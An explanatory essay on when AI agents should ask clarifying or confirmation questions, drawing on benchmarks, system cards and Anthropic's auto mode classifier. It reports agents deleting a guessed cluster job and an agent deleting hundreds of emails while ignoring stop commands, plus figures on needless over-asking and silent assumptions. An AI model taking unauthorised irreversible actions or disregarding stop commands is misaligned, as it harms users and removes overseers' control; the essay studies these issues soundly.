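# When AI agents should ask for clarification or confirmation

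## What it means for an agent to ask

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending email or buying things. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves out a lot. For example, *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to "book a flight to London" that omits the budget, the departure time and the acceptable number of layovers. Such an instruction is underspecified, meaning that it omits, blurs or contradicts something the agent needs to do the task correctly. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted details from complete tasks to test how agents would handle the gaps, and sorted the gaps by what was missing: the goal ("write the summary", without saying for whom), a constraint ("book a reasonable flight"), an input ("use the latest dataset", without saying where it is stored) or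 the context ("send the report to the team", when there are several teams).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents took more initiative than the user wanted. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several of them. In one, a user told the agent "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a cluster, a pool of computers that many people share. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job whose name was the closest match, and tried to delete it. The user might have meant a different job, and the one the agent picked might have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic has since built an automated check to block actions like this one, but the agent could also have avoided the problem by itself in more than one way.

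### Two kinds of question

The agent could have asked "Which job do you mean?" This is a clarifying question, which an agent asks to learn what the user wants or to get a fact it lacks. Or it could have said "I am about to delete the job called eval-2. Shall I go ahead?" This is a confirmation request, which an agent makes to get the user's approval for a specific action before taking it.

Agent products often handle clarification and confirmation separately. In its developer documentation, Anthropic describes one way for Claude to request permission to use a tool, for instance to delete files, and another for it to ask questions when a task has several valid approaches. Claude asks one to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options. When Claude requests permission, the user can approve the action, change it, refuse it with a reason, or approve it and allow matching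 actions without a prompt in future.

The answer to a clarifying question gives an agent information, but does not by itself give it permission to act. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records the two separately. If a user has set a $100 limit on a fare and the current quote is $120, the agent may not buy the ticket until the user raises the limit, even though its information is up to date. If the agent would pay a $348 fare with a $500 nonrefundable certificate, the remaining $152 would be lost. The user asked for the booking but never agreed to that loss, so the system requires approval of that specific loss at its current amount.

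The two kinds of question also require different work from the user. To answer "Which job?", the user has to supply the right name. With "Delete eval-2?", the agent has already guessed, and the user can catch a wrong guess only if they read the request and remember what eval-2 is.

### Four options

Asking is only one of the things an agent can do when something is unclear. It can also look the answer up, proceed on an assumption that it states to the user, or act in silence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, studied a close relative of the cluster incident, in which a user asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and two reservations carry that name. Borrowing from linguistics, they observe that such a request takes certain claims for granted, here that exactly one reservation fits. On their standard an agent may act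 only if each of those claims meets one of three conditions:

- what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true;
- the user has settled the claim when asked, or has explicitly authorised the action as it stands;
- the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

An agent over-reaches if it acts without meeting any of these conditions. The first condition can be defined exactly. Let σ be the set of situations compatible with everything the agent has seen, and φ the set of situations in which the claim is true. The claim is settled if σ lies entirely inside φ, refuted if the two sets do not overlap, and open otherwise.

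A user who says "Cancel my job" assumes that only one job fits the description and that it belongs to them. If the agent had **asked** which job the user meant, the answer would have settled both points, provided the user knew the job's name. Answering would have taken the user a few seconds.

If the agent had **looked the answer up**, it would have listed the running jobs with their owners. If the user owned only one, it would not have needed to ask, and if the user owned three, it could have asked a shorter and better question. The agent did consult the cluster, but it used the result to find the most similar name and never established that only one job fitted. Some researchers put the preference for looking things up in the agent's instructions. A prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) allows one concise question about what the user intends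 and includes the instruction "Do not ask about data retrievable from tools."

**Proceeding on a stated assumption** would have meant a message such as "I took 'my job' to mean eval-2 and have cancelled it." This protects the user only if someone can reverse the cancellation, and a deleted job may take hours of computation with it. If the cluster allowed it, the agent could have suspended the job and said so, which leaves time to object. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which that company sets out how its models should behave, draws the line in a similar place. When a user's intent is unclear the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate, but an agent that takes actions should keep down the irreversible costs of a misunderstanding. (That is the October 2025 text; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record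 a revision in August 2026.)

The agent chose to **act in silence**. When an agent guesses right, the user gets what they wanted with no effort, and nobody wants an agent to announce every choice of file name. But when it guesses wrong, the user finds out late, or a colleague does.

Which option an agent takes depends heavily on what its tools show it. Zhao and colleagues ran 36 earlier models on sixteen tasks like the Sophia Silva one, each with an irreversible action. With a single matching record, the models acted in 80% of runs. When there were two matching records and the search listed both, they acted in 20%. When it showed one record and a count of two, they acted in 54%, although the count was enough to show that the request was ambiguous. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted when the search listed both records or gave the count.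 They acted in 93% to 100% of runs when the search returned only the first match and no sign of another. That result reflects the search tool more than the models, because nothing in the search result indicated that the request was ambiguous.

Models often neglected to state their assumptions. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier models, those that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted after a search had reported a second record, 11 told the user about that record in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

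### Too many questions and too few

An agent over-asks when it asks a question whose answer would not have changed the result, and under-asks when it doesn't ask one whose answer would have. If the user of the cluster had only one job running, asking "Which job?" would have been over-asking. If the user had three and the agent deleted the wrong one without asking, it under-asked. These definitions depend on the outcome, but the agent has to decide beforehand whether to ask, based on how likely the job with the closest name is to be the wrong one and how much harm deleting the wrong job would do.

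Missing information can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. On a set of 100 tool-use tasks, Pu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task at least once in three tries (a measure called pass@3) when the instructions were complete. This fell to 47% when details were deleted, but rose to 78% when the model also had a tool for asking the user. Models differed widely in how often they used that tool. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. A model can also ask unnecessary questions and still fail to ask the ones that matter. Across all the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked something, a judging model found over-asking in 38% and under-asking in 21%.

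Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same mixture. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been requests for confirmation, which naturally repeat what the user has said, so they shouldn't all be counted as wasted. When the user asked to review an action before it was taken, the agents asked questions in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. When the user told them to go ahead and act, they asked in 16%. Users' omissions were concentrated in tasks that called for finding information, but on those tasks only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. *AgentAbstain* (2026)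 cites earlier research with similar results, including one benchmark on which ten models all asked too little, increasingly so as conversations grew longer, and another on which agents tended to invent missing details.

### What a question costs

Questions have drawbacks, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Pu and colleagues name three drawbacks, including interruption and delay. A question interrupts the user, who has to drop other work, recall what the agent was doing and think about the answer. It also delays the task. In Anthropic's developer tools, requests for clarification and confirmation both pause the agent until a reply arrives, and the pause can last indefinitely. If the user who typed "cancel my job" has gone to lunch, the unwanted job keeps running until they come back.

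The third is lost trust, on the reasoning that people stop relying on an assistant that keeps asking. Dong and colleagues share this worry, but neither group measured it. In the best recent experiment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Each person then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief. The people who had answered questions were more satisfied, and their general trust in the assistant was no different. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unaltered, including the faulty ones. The experiment tested only two well-chosen questions before an answer, so frequent interruptions might still reduce trust. It does suggest that a question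 can make users less vigilant even when they are glad to have been asked. Confirmation requests carry a related risk, approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

### How training comes into it

Whether a model asks depends partly on how its developers trained it. In *preference training*, raters, who may be people or other AI models, compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of response the raters prefer. If raters tend to prefer a finished answer over a clarifying question, the model will learn to answer without asking.

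*Reinforcement learning* lets the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The score is called the *reward*. If the reward counts only the finished task, a question earns credit only through its effect on the result. If the reward also deducts something for each question, the model learns to ask sparingly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) rewards the decision to ask and the quality of the question separately. Its method credits a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer, and adds a bonus or penalty depending on whether the request was ambiguous. The paper uses training because instructions alone had failed. Models told to ask when necessary either asked every time or asked questions too vague to help.

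Such training needs far more conversations than developers could hold with real people, so a *simulated user*, a language model or program playing the person, usually gives the replies. Researchers also use simulated users in tests. The one that Pu and colleagues built has access to the complete original task, answers only questions about the deleted details, and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. Simulated users can be unrealistic, however. A prompt in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tells the simulated user that it asked an ambiguous question and that "You know exactly what you meant." Real users often don't know exactly what they meant, and they may not remember what they called a job they started last week.

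### Four views and where they part

Four answers to the question of when an agent should ask have taken shape.

- An agent should get the user's approval before every consequential action, so that the user sees the name of the job before the job is gone.
- An agent should normally fill in the details itself and stop only in exceptional cases, because, as OpenAI puts it, "requiring explicit confirmation for every step would often be impractical".
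- An agent should ask whenever the expected improvement in the result is worth more than the user's time and effort, which is the position of Dong and colleagues.
- Asking well is a skill that training has suppressed in today's models, and different training can restore it.

The last view is a diagnosis, so someone who holds it can also accept any of the other three as the rule a well-trained agent should follow. Those three do conflict, in large part over facts. Approval before every consequential action protects people only if they read what they approve. Letting the agent proceed is safest when it could have found the answer without the user, and riskiest when it could not. Weighing each question's value against the burden of asking it assumes that agents can tell useful questions from useless ones and know whether to ask at the start or halfway through the work. It also leaves open whether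 an agent should ask the same question of someone who enjoys being consulted and someone who does not. The hope placed in training is justified only if models trained to ask do better with real people as well as simulated ones.

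## The case for asking before every consequential action

People who hold that an agent should ask before every consequential action want it to ask just before it acts. If the agent has drafted an email to a client or selected four hundred messages for deletion, the user can still correct any mistake before it does harm. Once the agent acts, the client has the email and the messages may be gone for good. The agent needn't ask before reading a page or comparing prices, on this view, because those actions do no lasting harm.

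Agents make mistakes, and some mistakes are permanent. This reason for asking weakens as models improve, but the case also rests on authority and responsibility. On authority, the money in a user's account belongs to the user, and an agent that correctly predicts "she would buy this ticket" still has no instruction to buy it. On responsibility, if a manager reads and approves a dismissal letter, the employee and the company know who can explain the decision, whereas nobody can hold an agent to account in the same way.

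The strongest arguments for asking before every consequential action are about authority and responsibility, because they apply however rarely the agent errs. They don't quite justify asking every time, though. A user can authorize actions in advance, as with the $100 limit on a fare, and the agent then needs no further approval within that limit. And a manager who clicks "approve" without reading is only formally responsible, which is why approval fatigue is the main objection to this policy.

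In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument for keeping people in control. They distinguish five levels of agent. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. They consider how handing over more control affects fourteen values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. Efficiency can improve or suffer, while the risks to privacy, safety and security grow. They conclude that nobody should build systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and that systems which leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading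 for North America and people found the error by checking one warning system against another.

This argument draws on a survey of products and literature, and it doesn't measure how much harm each level of autonomy causes. Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable ways to override an agent and clear limits on what it may do, but they don't call for approval of every consequential action. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so how the argument applies to them depends heavily on what counts as a predefined constraint. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that operations that look safe individually can combine into something harmful. Approving steps one at a time may miss this, because the user may never see the combination.

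### From a principle to a policy

To apply this view, a developer has to decide which actions are consequential. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes the risks and safety tests of an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, is a detailed early account of how one company did this. OpenAI listed the goals users might have and the actions each would involve, then graded each action by how much it could harm the user or others and how easily someone could undo it. Buying shoes, for example, involves searching, going to the checkout and paying, and the payment is the step that calls for a safeguard. Operator also had to ask for confirmation before sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

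OpenAI judged some actions too risky to allow even with confirmation, so Operator would not buy or sell stocks. On certain sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI also put the policy in Operator's system prompt. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy, which circulates as *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*. Under the prompt, the model must get confirmation before the final step of any task with "external side effects", including purchases, deletions, edits, appointments and messages. It must not ask before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) remarked that Operator asks users for confirmation a lot. The rule is simple to follow, but it requires confirmation for moving a file just as it does for sending a large payment.

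An instruction works better if the model has been trained to follow it. When OpenAI moved Operator to a version of its o3 model, it fine-tuned that model on datasets meant to teach it when to confirm and when to refuse. The model learned a single confirmation policy for everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company now trains its models to follow whatever confirmation policy is in their instructions. OpenAI sets a policy for high-risk actions, and developers who build on the model can add their own. A company whose agent sends hundreds of routine reminders could let the agent send those without asking and still require approval for refunds. OpenAI can also fix faults in its own policy by rewriting the text, without retraining the model.

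### How often agents stop when they should

OpenAI ran its Operator model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards, primarily confirmations, cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That reduction depends on users catching the mistakes the agent shows them, and a wrong date in a reminder is easier to miss than a wrong dish.

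The usual measure of compliance is recall, the share of cases calling for confirmation in which the model asks. Operator scored 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported 91% for Operator's successor, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because the test had wrongly marked many cases as failures. Among the most serious actions, the agent asked before every financial transaction, every change to document permissions, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

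OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) shows the same pattern. GPT-5.5 asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions, 98% of high-stakes communications and 94% of other actions that needed it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also scored 94% on the last group, so GPT-5.5 showed no improvement there. These scores are not comparable with those from 2025 because OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in March. If everyday use resembled the test, an agent that took fifty actions from the last group in a week would take about three of them without asking.

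Recall has a serious weakness as a measure, because an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Judging a confirmation policy also requires knowing how often the agent asks for no good reason. OpenAI has begun to count "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in tests on conversations resembling ordinary use. It lists the habit, which it had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, among deceptive behaviours. That classification is surprising, but it does mean that OpenAI treats over-asking as a fault to correct.

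Users care most about whether anything went wrong, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how often it did. OpenAI tested four models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project-management software. It deliberately made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, but each could be completed safely. Each model worked with and without the written confirmation policy. The table gives the percentage of harmful outcomes, first without the policy and then with it.

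| Model | All harmful outcomes | Unauthorised transactions | Leaks of data | Unauthorised messages to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 → 7.2 | 33.5 → 5.3 | 15.4 → 8.5 | 15.6 → 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 → 5.7 | 24.6 → 4.6 | 9.6 → 4.6 | 10.6 → 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 → 8.0 | 38.0 → 7.4 | 14.1 → 8.8 | 12.9 → 8.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 → 3.0 | 6.8 → 4.3 | 4.3 → 4.5 | 1.7 → 1.4 |

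The policy made a large difference for the three GPT-5.6 models. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It reduced data leaks less, perhaps because an agent can give information away without taking a step that looks final. GPT-6 Astra gained little from the policy because it seldom caused harm without it. This doesn't establish that better models need confirmation less, because OpenAI had trained Astra both to be careful with consequential actions and to follow confirmation policies. Astra may no longer need the rule, or it may have already learned it, and the test can't distinguish the two. Readers who need the latest figures can check OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

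### What the developers' general rules say

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its models to get approval for everything. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec proposes that the user and the agent agree in advance on a "scope of autonomy", which covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. This preserves the user's authority with fewer interruptions, but it requires the user to foresee what might come up.

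Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. It warns that stopping to wait for a person during long autonomous tasks can take a lot of time, and says Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as posing the question and continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. But Anthropic asks for special caution with potentially destructive actions, and says the moment before one is when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It leaves the decision to Claude's judgment, whereas a strict confirmation policy would require Claude to ask before every consequential action.

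### Summer Yue's inbox

A confirmation rule protects the user only if the agent still follows it when it is about to act. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had failed to follow one. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and had gained Yue's trust. Yue then gave it access to the real inbox. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*, Yue had told the agent to suggest what to delete or archive and to confirm before acting.

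The agent began deleting emails instead. Yue sent commands from a phone to stop it, but it kept going, and Yue had to get to the computer running it: "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. According to Yue, the real inbox was far larger than the test one, so the agent had to compress its record of the conversation to make room, and the compression removed the instruction to ask first.

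The case partly supports the view, since a confirmation request before the first deletion would have saved the emails. But it also shows a weakness in relying on the model to ask. Yue's instruction was only text in the agent's working memory, and nothing else prevented a deletion once that text was gone. A program outside the model that blocked deletions until Yue approved them would have worked even after the instruction was lost. Weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox were also poor evidence about a large one, because the fault appeared only at the larger size.

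### A theorem about asking for help

Yue could not have let the agent learn from its mistakes, because the first mistake was the one to prevent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem mathematically. Most learning methods that come with guarantees work by trying everything and correcting errors afterwards, which is no use when an error is irreparable. In their model an agent acts over T rounds and can put a limited number of questions to a mentor. Let μₜ be the chance that its action in round t avoids catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, which is the product

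μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Small risks compound quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps querying the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's decisions can follow any pattern, the agent may learn nothing about the next case from earlier answers, and it can't safely experiment to find out. This result is the best theoretical support for an agent that never stops asking.

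The second result is more hopeful. It assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in the standard setting, where mistakes do no permanent harm, and that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one. Under these assumptions, there is an algorithm whose rate of asking falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows, while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. For example, an agent would learn easily from a user who never lets it delete anything from a client and lets it delete all newsletters. The agent would ask often at first and later only about unfamiliar messages.

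So the theorem supports asking before every consequential action only when the user's decisions have no pattern the agent can learn. It also assumes a mentor who shows the agent what to do, which is more informative than answering a confirmation request, since a user who sees "Delete these 400 emails?" can only accept or reject the agent's proposal. And the guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent whose mentor approves every deletion without looking will learn to delete.

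## The case for letting the agent proceed

The theorem of Plaut and colleagues concerns mistakes that nobody can undo. The case for letting agents proceed starts from the fact that most of what they do carries less risk. An agent that searches a folder, drafts a reply or edits a file with saved earlier versions can make a mistake without doing much harm. Stopping to ask about such things uses up the time the user hoped to save by delegating. If the agent has to guess, it can say what it assumed, and the user can correct it afterwards. People who take this view still want the agent to stop before it does something drastic, but they think few actions are drastic enough to require it.

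For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions, sampled at random from the traffic of customers who build on its models. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where people can undo most work, and the sampling gave extra weight to agents that make long series of small edits. So the share may well be higher for an agent that handles someone's correspondence or money, but even if it were several times higher, the great majority of actions would be reversible.

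The same figure also supports the case for more confirmation. If fewer than one action in a hundred is irreversible, asking before each of those would rarely interrupt users. The main disagreement is about the much larger group of reversible changes, such as moving a file, for which Operator's rules required confirmation.

### What stopping costs

An agent that stops to ask a question when nobody is there to answer can lose a whole night of work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and had three code changes ready in the morning. If it had asked for permission at 10:05, it would probably have waited all night for an answer.

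Agents also ask about things they already know. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents that turn an engineer's written brief into a specification for design software. When the main model could ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that left nothing out. When it was limited to asking about points it had marked as assumptions, the needless questions stopped, but three correct results were lost because it didn't ask about some of those points.

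Questions also don't reliably improve the result. *PersonaCUABench* compared runs of the same task with and without a question from the agent. Four models scored higher when they asked, and five scored lower. Part of the trouble was that the simulated user's answers contradicted the task 9% of the time. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, and the others 0.29. Agents may ask more when a run is already going badly, so this comparison doesn't prove that the questions did harm. Scale AI's *ASPI* paper (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that asking can also add a security risk, because the reply gives an attacker another way to reach the agent.

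### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025), published in August, includes text that developers can add to an agent's instructions to make it ask less. Under these instructions, the agent must never stop or hand back to the user because it is uncertain, and must not ask the user to confirm or clarify assumptions. *GPT-5 for Coding*, an OpenAI tip sheet from the same year, says the agent should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed with it, and tell the user about it after finishing. The reason given is that "you can always adjust later".

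A deleted file with no backup is an exception, and Kotha and colleagues allowed for such cases. They advised developers to define when the agent may hand a task back, and to set different thresholds for different tools. An agent about to use a payment tool should ask the user even if it is only slightly unsure, whereas an agent about to run a search should hardly ever ask. But these exceptions were in the advice surrounding the block of text, so a developer who copied only the block would have got an agent without them.

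The guide also reports that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, found that GPT-5 sometimes interrupted long tasks unnecessarily to ask the user for clarification or next steps. Cursor then told the model more about the product, including that users could undo or reject its edits, and the model worked for longer without interrupting. The argument for proceeding is most convincing in a case like this, where the agent has good reason to believe that a wrong guess would be easy to reverse.

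OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, its advice for its current models, is more careful. It still favours action, but it limits the agent to "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and tells it to state them. The agent should stop to clarify if the scope of the task changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user needs to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. Developers can also let the agent ask a question and carry on with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

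According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption, and it can stop when the user expected it to keep going. OpenAI therefore supplies prompts that encourage it to continue. In one of them, the agent must do all the work it already has authority to do before it asks, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". An agent building a website would finish the site and ask only before publishing it. The user waits less, but if the agent misunderstood the request, the user finds out only once the site is complete.

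### Whether users correct assumptions later

Users have to notice that an assumption is wrong before they can correct it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether setting out the assumptions clearly helps. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They had the agent's usual log of steps and screenshots for every task. For half of the tasks, they also had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the evidence for each.

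People who spotted a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the list and 271 without it. But the list hardly affected accuracy. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% without it, a difference of two judgments out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, the list made them more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The study is small, and the list put green ticks beside the requirements the agent believed it had met, which may account for the extra confidence. Still, the result suggests that disclosing a bad assumption may not be enough for users to catch it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* similarly reports that inspecting the specification an agent had written didn't reliably reveal where it had invented an interpretation of the brief.

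Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that an agent's assumptions can be arbitrary. The agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State on Seattle Children's Museum's website, which shows all its prices on one page, but consistently assumed the opposite on Seattle Aquarium's, which makes visitors tick a box to claim residency. The difference seems to have come from the layout of the websites. The researchers still don't recommend asking about every such decision, because they expect that would overburden users.

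Delay makes correction harder, because later work builds on the mistake. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, where each request after the first started from the code left by the previous one. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Some of that drop occurred because a chain has twenty chances to fail, but the mistakes also spread. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code, and the agents rarely went back to repair the code. When they received an outside message that a request had failed and had one chance to fix it, they completed 59% of the chains, and the mistakes they repaired no longer harmed later requests.

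These were programming errors in response to detailed specifications, and the agents didn't know they had made them. When an agent states an assumption, the user can at least see it. But a test can catch a programming error, while the user may be the only one who can tell that the agent built the wrong thing. "You can always adjust later" is therefore reasonable advice for a user who will look at the work soon, but much weaker for one who will come back after twenty more requests.

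### How auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers a way to let an agent proceed without relying on either the agent or the user to catch every mistake. By default it used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Users who found this tiresome could confine the agent to a sealed-off environment, which took effort to set up, or turn off the prompts and have no protection. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. In its March 2026 account of the design, Anthropic divides actions into three tiers:

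- Claude can freely read files, search, and do anything the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let almost anything through.
- Claude can also create and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes through version control.
- Everything else goes to the automated check, including other commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

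The check works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the action again in the second stage, reasoning before it decides. In both stages it receives only the user's messages and the actions Claude has attempted. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the model to a bad decision.

The check starts from the user's own words to work out what they authorised, and treats anything Claude chose by itself as unauthorised. "Clean up my branches" doesn't permit Claude to delete a whole batch of branches, which are parallel versions of the code. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it permits nothing. The check also has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletions and changes to shared jobs that the agent didn't create, and users can adjust these rules.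 Anthropic tried a version that received only the actions and none of the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

In the "cancel my job" incident, the check would block the deletion because the user never named the job that Claude picked. Claude would then receive the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. It could look the job up properly or ask the user. Claude Code brings in the user automatically only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If a script started the session and there is no user to ask, Claude Code ends the session instead. A mistaken block therefore usually means that Claude has to make one more attempt, whereas a confirmation request would have interrupted the user.

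Auto mode handles most confirmation requests but doesn't answer clarifying questions for the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves Claude's tool for asking the user questions, the deletion of certain critical folders, or any tool the user has marked as one to ask about. A user can therefore require approval for every database change and let the rest proceed.

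### What the check gets wrong

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In 52 real cases where Claude had overreached, the check missed 17%, or about nine. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to avoid about 95% of the needless blocks.

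With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised that the action was dangerous but read too much into something the user had agreed to earlier. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases the user had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions and found no fix that was worth its side effects. This is a problem for the whole approach, because an agent that fills in details has to judge how much the user's words authorise, and the check meant to catch its mistakes often gets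 that same judgment wrong.

Anthropic considers the check's miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The second group may be small, since 1,053 paid testers in a later Anthropic study caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did.

### Rollout and reported gains

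Auto mode began as a research preview for teams. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. Large organisations on Enterprise plans had to opt in at first, and Anthropic said it would email their administrators before changing that.

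Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. It also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic sells the product, and neither figure comes from a controlled experiment. Developers who adopt auto mode may have been more productive to begin with, and a count of code changes doesn't measure how useful the changes were. The longer stretches of work are expected, since auto mode removes most of the prompts that interrupt Claude.

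Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its monitoring had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what. Still, it counts against the assumption that removing approval prompts must lead to more damage.

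Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users do. Vorwerck reports that Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Zhou, who otherwise uses auto mode for all coding, reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, more from personal preference than concern about error rates: "I personally don't like Claude to just act on my behalf".

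## The case for asking only when the answer is worth the interruption

Engineers who let auto mode approve code changes but check their outgoing messages by hand are weighing how much a mistake would matter against the trouble of checking. A third view is that the agent should do this weighing itself for each question. It should ask if it expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify interrupting the user, and otherwise it should act. On this view, no type of action always requires a question.

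### From statistics to scheduling software

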